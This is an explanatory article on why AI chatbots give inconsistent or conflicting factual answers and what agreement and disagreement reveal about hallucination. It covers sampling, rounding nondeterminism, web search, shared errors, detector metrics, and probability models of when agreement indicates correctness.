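# Factual disagreement between AI chatbots and what it reveals about hallucination

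## Hallucination, consistency and correctness

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are built on large language models, which are computer programs that write text. They answer factual questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently a minute later, and chatbots from different companies can disagree. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, and requested only the number. They report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the chatbot Meta AI did about as badly, and their answers included 6 and 7.

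Someone who could not check the spelling could still tell from those ten trials that at least one answer was wrong, because two and three cannot both be right. The trials would not show that both were wrong, and if DeepSeek-V3 had answered "2" every time, there would have been no warning at all. Many researchers now study how far consistency, or giving the same answer each time, is evidence of correctness.

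### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities is called *sampling*.

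A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, temperature 0.5 sharpens them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and temperature 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token (*greedy decoding*), so in principle a repeated question always gets the same answer.

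Each token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, so generating an answer token by token amounts to drawing it from a probability distribution over whole answers. Asking the same question repeatedly shows how widely that distribution spreads. The simplest measure of the spread is the *agreement rate*, the share of one model's repeated answers that match its most common answer. This rate does not measure correctness, because it compares the answers only with each other, and a distribution can put 95% of its weight on a false answer. At temperature 0, a model is perfectly consistent, so if its greedy answer to a question is false, it gives that false answer every time.

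For this reason, experiments on consistency sample at temperatures above 0. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) judge the greedy answer and compare it with 15 samples at temperature 0.5. Other groups use different settings, and higher temperatures produce more variation, so agreement rates from different experiments are not directly comparable.

### Hallucination and confabulation

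A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. For factual questions, this usually means a wrong answer. Researchers use the word loosely. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 31 different frameworks for hallucination, and applies the word to every kind of model error, including biases and failures of common sense. Tan and colleagues find the word so ambiguous that they use the term "error detection" instead.

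In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the narrower term *confabulation* only for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, a model repeatedly asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, with identical instructions, sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D. The researchers distinguish confabulations from errors with other causes, such as misconceptions in the training text and systematic failures of reasoning.

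Errors with different causes behave differently when a question is repeated. A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts, so if the date was rare or absent in the training text, the model has no pattern to use and many dates are about equally plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) explains that if the training text often repeats a popular falsehood, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, a model may encode it as a pattern. That kind of error should recur each time the question is asked.

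### Four cases

Consistency and correctness can combine in four ways. The first three examples below come from Orgad and colleagues, who asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, each trivia question 30 times at temperature 1. The last example is the birthday question.

| Case | Question | Answers | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | Which part of clothing classifies jobs as white or blue? | "Collar" 30 times | 100% |
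| Consistent and wrong | Which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000? | Caerleon 29 times, Blaenavon (correct) once | 97% |
| Inconsistent and sometimes right | Which letter appears in no US state's name? | Q (correct) 15 times, X 15 times | 50% |
| Inconsistent and always wrong | When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | Three different wrong dates in three trials | 33% |

Without an answer key, the tally for Caerleon looks nearly as good as the tally for "collar". Caerleon is a *self-consistent error*, a wrong answer that one model gives every time or nearly every time. The number of such errors a study finds depends on how much agreement it requires. Orgad and colleagues count a model as consistently incorrect when the same wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples. Tan and colleagues require every sample to match the greedy answer in meaning, so the Welsh question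 would not count because of the single "Blaenavon".

The correct answer can also appear among the samples without standing out from the wrong ones. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, the same model gave 22 different names. It named Barry Lancet most often, four times, and Frederick Forsyth, the actual author, only once.

For newer models, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, estimated how common the combinations are. They tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from financial exams and company accounts. Instead of plain repeats they used altered versions of each question, for example with new wording, reordered options or a translation, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. With 0.8 as the dividing line, the 23,170 observations fell out as follows:

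- consistent and right, 84.5%
- inconsistent, with the answer under test right, 6.8%
- consistent and wrong, 5.2%
- inconsistent, with the answer under test wrong, 3.5%

More of the wrong answers were consistent (1,213) than inconsistent (801). These categories do not match the table above exactly, because Zhang and colleagues marked one answer per observation as right or wrong, so a question that sometimes gets the right answer can fall into either inconsistent group. A model's answers also have more reason to vary when the wording changes than when the same question is simply repeated. Still, these are strong recent models, and most of their errors in this test would have passed a consistency check.

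### One model and several models

*Within-model inconsistency* occurs when one model gives answers with different meanings to the same question, and *cross-model disagreement* occurs when different models do. Differences in wording alone do not count, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues treat two answers as the same if each implies the other, and use this rule to calculate *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. The rule can be too strict. When asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as different answers even though both were correct.

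Other differences are real contradictions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports one between two runs of Claude 4.7 on whether HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, makes a site safe. One answer was that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the validity of the domain, and the other was that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or higher for quality, so a reader who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

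Two models can also contradict each other even though each gives the same answer every time. At least one of them is then making a self-consistent error, which repeating the question to that model would not have revealed.

Comparing models does not catch every error either, because two or more models can give the same wrong answer, which is called a *shared error*. In a *joint failure*, every model in a group is wrong on the same question, whether or not their answers match. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave the title of a 2002 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, DeepSeek gave a different title at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third at MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong. This was a joint failure without a shared error, so comparing the answers revealed a problem. If all three chatbots had given the same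 wrong title, the comparison would have missed it.

If two models are both wrong about a true-or-false claim, they must give the same answer, because there is only one way to be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) study that setting in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. With more options, two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. If a question has three wrong options and both models pick among them at random, they match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses that figure as the baseline for how often two wrong models should agree by chance.

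*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong on MMLU-Pro, an exam of more than 12,000 questions. Each of the 160 had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen randomly among them, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%. In the Spanish-language setting of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But the models rarely all missed the same question, and on 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right.

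Joint failure limits what anyone can gain by choosing among models' answers, since there is no right answer to choose when all are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method of selecting among their answers could have scored above 94.8% on that set. Shared error instead limits what anyone can detect by looking for disagreement.

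### Inferring truth from answers alone

Someone may have several answers to a factual question, from one model or several, but no answer key or documents to check them against. That person can infer little from logic alone about whether a given answer is true. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, but if they agree, both may be right or both wrong. Any further inference is probabilistic and depends on how often a model repeats its own errors and how often different models make the same ones.

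People want such a signal because they have no reference answer for most of the questions they ask. Farquhar and colleagues looked for a method that works even for questions "to which humans might not know the answer". Zhang and colleagues explain that confidentiality and compliance rules often prevent financial firms from sharing correct answers, so agreement is used instead. Gorbett and colleagues point out that when one model is used to audit another, labels are missing in the settings where the audit matters most. Extra answers, by contrast, require only computing time, and anyone with access to a chatbot can collect them.

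A *detector* uses the answers to give each one a score, which is higher when the answer is more suspect. Researchers test detectors on questions with an answer key, and most report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

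Suppose someone asks a model five questions, ten times each, and scores each question by the share of its ten answers that differ from the most common one. The most common answer is right for three questions, which score 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and wrong for two, which score 0.2 and 0.7. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, because 0.7 is higher than all three right answers' scores and 0.2 is higher than two. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

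Suppose the model repeats the milder of its errors all ten times, so its score drops from 0.2 to 0. That answer now ties with one right answer and scores below the other two, and the AUROC falls to 3.5/6, or 0.58. If the model repeated both errors every time, the AUROC would be 1/6, or 0.17. The detector would then be worse than guessing, because it would rank the wrong answers as safer than most of the right ones. Tan and colleagues found a worse-than-guessing result in practice, measuring an AUROC of 0.36 for semantic entropy on one model's self-consistent errors.

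AUROC measures how well a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones, and it stays the same whether errors are common or rare. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still flag mostly right answers. For example, a detector's cut-off might catch 70% of wrong answers and also flag 25% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 74% of the flagged answers are errors. If 9% are wrong, roughly the rate Zhang and colleagues saw, only 22% of the flagged answers are errors.

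## Why chatbots give different answers, and how often they do

Detectors based on consistency treat differing answers as a sign that the model lacks the relevant information, which is often correct. But answers can also differ because of rounding on a server, the phrasing of the question or the web pages a search returned, and someone looking at two conflicting answers usually can't tell why they differ.

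### Chance and rounding

The most familiar cause is random sampling. At temperatures above 0, a model can answer the same question differently with nothing else changed. What a changed answer shows about the model's knowledge depends on how its probability is spread across the possible answers. If one answer has 97% of the probability, any other answer is a rare slip. If the probability is spread over many dates, as it seems to have been for Adam Kalai's birthday, the model has no settled answer. Asking twice is a poor way to distinguish these cases, because a model split evenly between two answers still gives matching answers half the time, compared with about 94% of the time for a model with a 97% favourite.

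Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but identical requests can still produce different text on real servers. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

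The order changes because servers process several users' requests together to save time, which is called *batching*. According to researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, cited in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but a user's request lands in a different batch each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs at temperature 0 changed significantly with the batch size and with the number and type of processors. The effect was strong in BF16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Engineers can prevent this variation with specially written code, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems whose outputs are identical down to the last bit. Ordinary services don't promise this, and OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may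 get slightly different outputs.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that rounding differences are tiny, so they can change the chosen token only when the top two scores are close. In many of these cases, the two tokens lead to different wordings of the same answer. The difference indicates missing knowledge only if the tokens lead to different facts, such as two different years. But in a long answer, one changed word can lead to a different conclusion because the model builds on the text it has already written.

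### Wording, answer options and language

Every token of the question also affects the probabilities, so two phrasings with the same meaning can get different answers. If a model gives the right date for one phrasing and a wrong date for another, it probably has the right date stored in some form but doesn't recall it for the second phrasing. The right answer could also have been a lucky guess, which testing more phrasings would reveal. Sensitivity to paraphrase is therefore better evidence of unreliable recall than of missing knowledge. The test by Zhang and colleagues showed that even strong recent models are sensitive to such changes.

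Other text in the prompt can also affect the answer. Britain's Open Data Institute (ODI) found that models gave shorter and less accurate answers to questions about UK public services when the prompt included examples to follow. In multiple-choice tests, a model may also choose an option because of its position in the list. Researchers have measured this effect on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

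*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led audit of chatbots with web search, is a larger test of how question format affects answers. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots. They generated the questions from same-day BBC News reports in six languages. On a later day, they asked the questions both with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, so the options evidently helped the chatbots find the answer.

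They also changed single details in the questions, using four days of US and Canadian news. One article cited the Center for Progressive Reform's figure that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure. The right response was that there was not enough information, but 53% was among the options. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% on ordinary questions to 19% on altered ones, and Grok 4's fell from 96% to 70%. A user who misremembers a detail can get a different answer from one who remembers it correctly, even though the chatbot could have found the facts for both.

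Language can have a similar effect. The chatbots in the audit averaged 79% on Hindi questions and between 89% and 91% in each of the other five languages. Language alone may not explain the gap, because the questions differed between languages and the Hindi set had more of the local stories that chatbots find difficult everywhere. The individual errors are more informative. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a Hindi question about India's share of the world's merchant mariners. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot, which had understood the question, used the wrong page, an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

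### Web search, updates and training data

Different chatbots also read different pages when asked the same question. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues think this partly reflects which companies comply with the BBC's restrictions on automated copying. Answers about recent news depend heavily on the pages a chatbot finds. When the researchers turned search off, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. They attributed 39% of the 1,497 errors in the main test to a failure to find relevant material and 33% to a source on the same topic with different details. Two chatbots may disagree about today's news only because they found different pages, with neither having learned the answer in training.

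The web also changes between one question and the next. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims shortly before publishing an article on each claim, and again afterwards. Several models had wrongly accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real, and all of them corrected themselves after publication. Other errors persisted. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor. The articles may not have caused every correction, because sampling alone can change an answer, but some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact. Google objected that the test used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel meant for developers.

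Companies also update models, search indexes and safety filters without changing a model's name, so two answers given a month apart may come from different systems. If the fact has not changed, a contradiction shows that at least one version was wrong, but it gives little information about how certain the current version is.

Chatbots also give different answers because they are trained differently. Companies train on different collections of text, stop collecting at different dates and fine-tune their models in different ways, so a rare fact may be in one model's training text and absent from another's. If two models without web search keep giving different answers to a clear question about a fixed fact, at least one of them lacks the fact or has learned a false version. This kind of disagreement indicates missing knowledge most directly, but it does not show which model lacks it.

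### How often one chatbot changes its answer

In *Unstable Intelligence*, a Washington State University study, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, with identical prompts, whether the research had supported each one. The free version was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and 80% in 2025, when it ran on GPT-5 mini.

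The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because ChatGPT answered "true" far too often and recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. It could have scored 80% overall only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%.

Published accounts differ on what the study's consistency figure of 73% means. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes it as the share of statements that ChatGPT judged correctly on all ten prompts. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, describes it as the share that got ten identical answers, right or wrong. If the university is right, the other 27% of statements contributed only 7 points to the overall accuracy of 80%, so ChatGPT was right about them only about a quarter of the time. It must have judged many of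 them wrongly on most or all of the ten tries, and its answers may have changed for fewer than 27% of statements. If Petrova is right, its answers changed for 27% of statements, and an unknown part of the 73% was consistently wrong.

Some answers did change, and Cicek reports several cases in which ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times. These changes probably reflect missing knowledge, because unless ChatGPT had learned the paper's result, it had to guess from how plausible the hypothesis sounded. The questions were also unusually hard to mark, because research findings can be mixed and the test allowed only two answers. GPT-5 mini was a small model in 2025 and is well behind the best models now, so the 73% is not a reliable estimate for current chatbots.

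Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* follows newer systems over a longer period. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, then marked the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Among other things, staff checked whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and clear failures of consistency were limited to "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Outdated information was a recurring problem. Twenty-two questions are too few to establish a general rate of inconsistency, but daily repetition can reveal changes that ten requests in one afternoon would miss.

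### How often chatbots disagree with each other

The Stanford audit asked each chatbot each question once, so it measured differences between chatbots and not within them. On multiple-choice questions, the share of correct answers was:

- Gemini 3 Flash, 95.6%
- Grok 4, 95.0%
- Gemini 3 Pro, 93.7%
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 90.4%
- GPT-5, 85.0%
- GPT-4o mini, 69.0%

Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on 4.4% of the questions and GPT-5 on 15.0%, so they disagreed on between 10.6% and 19.4%. The lower figure assumes that GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer as Gemini on every question Gemini missed, and the higher figure assumes that they never missed the same question. Both figures count the few unreadable answers as wrong, as in the audit. The two chatbots therefore gave matching answers to at least four in five questions, on material where both were mostly right.

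A widely quoted survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026), found much more disagreement. Jordanov gave 1,000 claims to five systems in May 2026. On 672 claims, at least one system disagreed with the majority or there was no majority. The claims came from users of a fact-checking platform run by Lenz, the survey's publisher. Lenz therefore has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough, although it has published the verdicts on each claim for others to check.

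The five systems were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro both with and without web search. Each had to choose "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false", with no definitions, explanation or option to abstain. In August, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a second study under the same title, repeated the exercise with new claims and newer models, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This time all five systems searched the web and gave their reasoning before a verdict. The scale had five labels, from "true" through "mixed" to "false", each with a short definition. The overall rate barely moved, but the most serious contradictions became much rarer:

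| Widest gap between any two verdicts | May, 1,000 claims | August, 997 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 328 (33%) | 365 (37%) |
| One step on the scale | 329 (33%) | 400 (40%) |
| Two or more steps, but not "true" against "false" | 132 (13%) | 198 (20%) |
| "True" against "false" | 211 (21%) | 34 (3%) |

The fall from 211 to 34 has no single explanation because so much changed between the two studies. Better models, web search and written reasoning may all have contributed. The extra label gave models another option when they were uncertain, and the August claims may have been easier.

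Neither study estimates how often the models were wrong, because neither had an answer key. Jordanov argues that only one label can be correct for each claim, so a split proves that at least one model chose a wrong label. This holds if the labels have sharp boundaries, but it is much less convincing when the split is between "true" and "mostly true". Gaps of one step made up 49% of the splits in May and 63% in August. Some one-step gaps still matter, since "mostly true" was next to "misleading" on the May scale and a reader would take those two verdicts very differently.

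Each system also gave only one verdict per claim, so part of the disagreement may be chance. The two versions of Gemini in the May study gave different verdicts on 25% of claims. Web search may explain some of those differences, but we can't tell how many without knowing how often Gemini would change its own verdict on a second try.

### Differences without a hallucination

Models differ in how they use labels as well as in how they assess the facts. In the May study, Gemini 3 Pro without search chose one of the two middle labels for 6% of claims, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 45%. Two models with the same information would often disagree if one of them avoided the middle labels. Consistent with this, all five systems agreed 47% of the time when most of them chose "true", but never when most chose "mostly true". People have trouble with such labels too. Jordanov cites AVeriTeC, a collection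 of 4,568 real claims, on which human annotators scored 0.62 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Ambiguous questions can also have two defensible answers. One question in the Stanford audit was about the length of the border between India and Bangladesh. The BBC article gave 2,500 miles, while the usual official figure is 4,096 kilometres (about 2,545 miles). Each figure matched a different option, and the researchers marked only the article's as correct. The figures for Indian mariners may likewise describe different years or groups of workers. A chatbot that answers 10% is wrong about the BBC article, but it has not invented the number.

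Some facts change, so whether an answer is correct depends on its date. Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that gave £7,500 as the level at which political parties must declare donations. That was correct until November 2023, when the threshold rose to £11,180. The consumer organisation Which? found Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoting capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. These answers are wrong when presented as current, but two different answers can both be true if each states the date it applies to. In a test that runs for ten weeks, a chatbot may have to change its answer to stay correct.

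Rules that differ by place cause the same problem. Patients in England usually pay for prescriptions and patients in Wales do not, so one chatbot can answer "yes" and another "no" when a question about charges doesn't name the country. Full Fact found that several models gave the rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Each of these answers is correct somewhere but incomplete. Someone comparing chatbots can remove many of these false alarms by stating the date, the place and what the terms mean. Any remaining disagreement is better evidence that one of the answers is wrong.

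### How people react to conflicting answers

Most people see only one answer and may never learn that another was possible. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues had 252 participants each read one, two or three passages that a language model had written in response to the same question. Inconsistencies between passages lowered participants' opinion of the AI's ability but improved their understanding of the information. The improvement was clearest with two passages, which suggests that adding more does not keep helping.

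Kim, Vaughan and colleagues later studied whether inconsistencies stop people from accepting false answers. In their experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people used a language model's responses to answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the responses, whether or not they were correct. People relied less on incorrect responses when the explanation contradicted itself or the response came with sources. Both experiments showed people the inconsistency directly, and neither tested whether people would look for one by asking a second chatbot.

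Signs of a chatbot's error are easier to miss outside experiments. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report found that people tend to follow wrong automated advice, either because they overlook such signs or because they trust the system more than their own judgement. A chatbot's stated confidence does little to help users spot errors. In the August survey, Jordanov and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, and the models rated 76% of their answers 9 or 10, although the panel disagreed on most claims. Stanford HAI reports that about half of American adults who get news from chatbots have seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true.

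## What agreement and disagreement say about error

When two answers to a question with only one right answer conflict, as in the DEEPSEEK trials, at least one is wrong, but matching answers may both be right or both be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) describes this asymmetry in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, using two experts who take the same test. If they disagree on any question, they can't both have scored 100%, but if they agree on every question, any score is still possible.

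### The minimum error rate

When two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of questions, their error rates total at least 20% and average at least 10%. When one model answers the same question repeatedly, at most one of its different answers can be right, so its accuracy on that question can't exceed how often it gives its most common answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the same answer about the Welsh town 97% of the time, so its accuracy could have been as high as 97%, but only 3% of its answers were right.

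This minimum can be far below the true error rate. In Jordanov's May survey of five systems, 211 claims received both "true" and "false" verdicts, so at least 211 of the 5,000 verdicts, or 4.2%, were wrong. The systems may have made many more errors, both on those claims and on claims where they agreed.

The argument also fails if there is no single right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that human experts agreed 80% of the time when they compared pairs of chatbot responses for MT-Bench, a test of language models as judges. If every comparison had one correct verdict, the experts' average error rate would be at least 10%. But some pairs may have been too close for any verdict to be correct.

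*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the same logic to models that judge other models' work, using only how often each judge gave each verdict. In a sample of 25 MT-Bench comparisons, GPT-4 declared three ties. If eight of the pairs were really ties, GPT-4 recognised at most three of them. A program can check every possible answer key for one under which all the judges meet a minimum accuracy chosen by the user. If there is none, at least one judge falls short, and the program raises an alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that this alarm has no false positives. But judges who agree on everything never set it off, because the answer key might match their verdicts exactly.

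### Two models and their errors

Estimating how likely an answer is to be true requires assumptions about how the models err. For two models, four numbers are enough: their error rates p₁ and p₂, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the chance s that their answers match when both are wrong. The probability B of a joint failure is then:

B = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation as the extra overlap, B − p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two errors' standard deviations.

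Gorbett and colleagues use this formula for models that judge false claims, but it holds for any kind of question. They also point out that B can't exceed the lower of the two error rates. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of questions and the other on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions, but the overlap could be as high as 5%, ten times as much. The two models' accuracies alone therefore don't determine how often both are wrong.

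With B known, the other probabilities follow:

| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 right | 1 − p₁ − p₂ + B | p₂ − B |
| Model 1 wrong | p₁ − B | B |

The models agree if both are right or if they make a shared error, which has probability sB. The probability of agreement is therefore A = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + B + sB, and three useful quantities follow from it:

- the chance that an agreed answer is right: (1 − p₁ − p₂ + B) / A
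- the chance that model 1 is wrong when the two disagree: (p₁ − sB) / (1 − A)
- the share of model 1's errors that agreement hides: sB / p₁

For example, two models might each be right 70% of the time on questions with four options. In the first case below, their errors are independent and, when wrong, each model picks at random among the three wrong options. In the second, their errors are correlated and their wrong answers match more often.

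| | ρ = 0, s = 1/3 | ρ = 0.4, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 57% |
| Only one right | 42% | 25% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6% | 7% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3% | 10% |
| **Agreed answer is right** | 94% | 85% |
| **A given model is wrong when they disagree** | 56% | 61% |
| **Share of a model's errors hidden by agreement** | 10% | 35% |

The correlated pair agrees more often than the independent pair (68% of questions versus 52%), but its agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. A second chatbot chosen because it usually agrees with the first would be a poor check on it.

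When two models disagree, the chance that a given one is wrong rises from 30% to 56% for the independent pair and 61% for the correlated pair. Switching to the other model's answer doesn't help, because that answer is equally likely to be wrong. Both models are wrong in 12.5% of the independent pair's disagreements and 22% of the correlated pair's.

These figures are averages over questions of varying difficulty. Suppose each model is right 95% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 45% on the harder half, which still averages 70%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, those errors have a correlation of 0.30 over the whole set, because both models fail mostly on the hard questions. With s at 1/3, an agreed answer is right 99.9% of the time on the easier half and only 67% on the harder half. Agreement is therefore less reliable on hard questions, where people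 are most likely to want a second opinion.

### The number of possible wrong answers

Two wrong answers are less likely to match when a question has more possible wrong answers. In the next table, both models are still 70% accurate and are assumed to choose at random among the wrong answers when they err.

| Possible answers | s | Agreed answer is right, ρ = 0 | Agreed answer is right, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
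| 2 | 1 | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 94% | 91% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 98% | 97% |
| 100 | 1/99 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The two models may often get the same questions wrong, but when each question has a hundred possible answers, they rarely give the same wrong one. Correlated errors therefore hardly weaken agreement as evidence that an answer is correct.

In practice, some wrong answers attract more errors than others. If one of nine wrong options draws 60% of the errors and the other eight draw 5% each, s is 0.38 instead of 0.11. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models were both wrong on four-option questions, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a set where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. If s is 0.42 instead of 1/9, the 97% in the table falls to 89%.

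Chatbots can usually make a wider range of errors on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. If two of the chatbots asked about Adam Kalai's dissertation had given the same wrong title, university and year, the match would probably not have been a coincidence, although both could have found those details on the same web page. Chatbots are more likely to give the same wrong answer when that answer is popular, such as a common misconception, even if thousands of other answers are possible.

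### Disagreement as an estimate of error

For some neural networks, the disagreement rate is close to the error rate. Two networks that each misclassify a share ε of test images can disagree on none of the images, if their errors are identical, or on a share of up to 2ε, if they never err on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported that networks trained on separate data disagreed at a rate close to ε. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found almost the same for networks trained on the same images that differed only in random details of training.

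In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, networks that differed only in their random starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of pictures. When the training pictures differed too, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%.

The formula for two models' disagreement rate, p₁ + p₂ − (1 + s)B, shows why this is surprising. If both have error rate ε, disagreement equals ε only when B is ε/(1 + s), so at least half of each model's errors must be on questions the other also gets wrong. Disagreement overestimates the error rate if B is smaller than this and underestimates it if B is larger. In the worked example, the models in both pairs have an error rate of 30%, but the independent pair disagrees on 48% of questions and the correlated pair on 32%.

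Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate, on average, if the networks are *calibrated* as a group. Suppose someone trains a network many times to tell cats from dogs, and 70% of the trained copies label a certain picture "cat". The group is calibrated if 70% of the pictures that get this share of "cat" labels really are cats, and likewise for every other share. Two copies disagree about such a picture with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. The error rate is also 0.42, because 30% of copies are wrong about the cats and 70% are wrong about the dogs. Statistically, the true label is like the output of one more copy, so two copies differ from each other as often, on average, as one copy differs from the truth.

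The theorem also covers a single model that samples its answers. If a chatbot were calibrated in this sense, the chance that two of its answers differed would equal the chance that a given answer was wrong. It could still make self-consistent errors, but only rarely, since just 3% of the answers it gave 97% of the time would be wrong. A chatbot that makes errors like "Caerleon" more often than that has an error rate higher than its disagreement rate.

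Checking whether a model is calibrated requires knowing the right answers. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) therefore calls the approach circular, because anyone who has the right answers can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the final version of their paper and suggested that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

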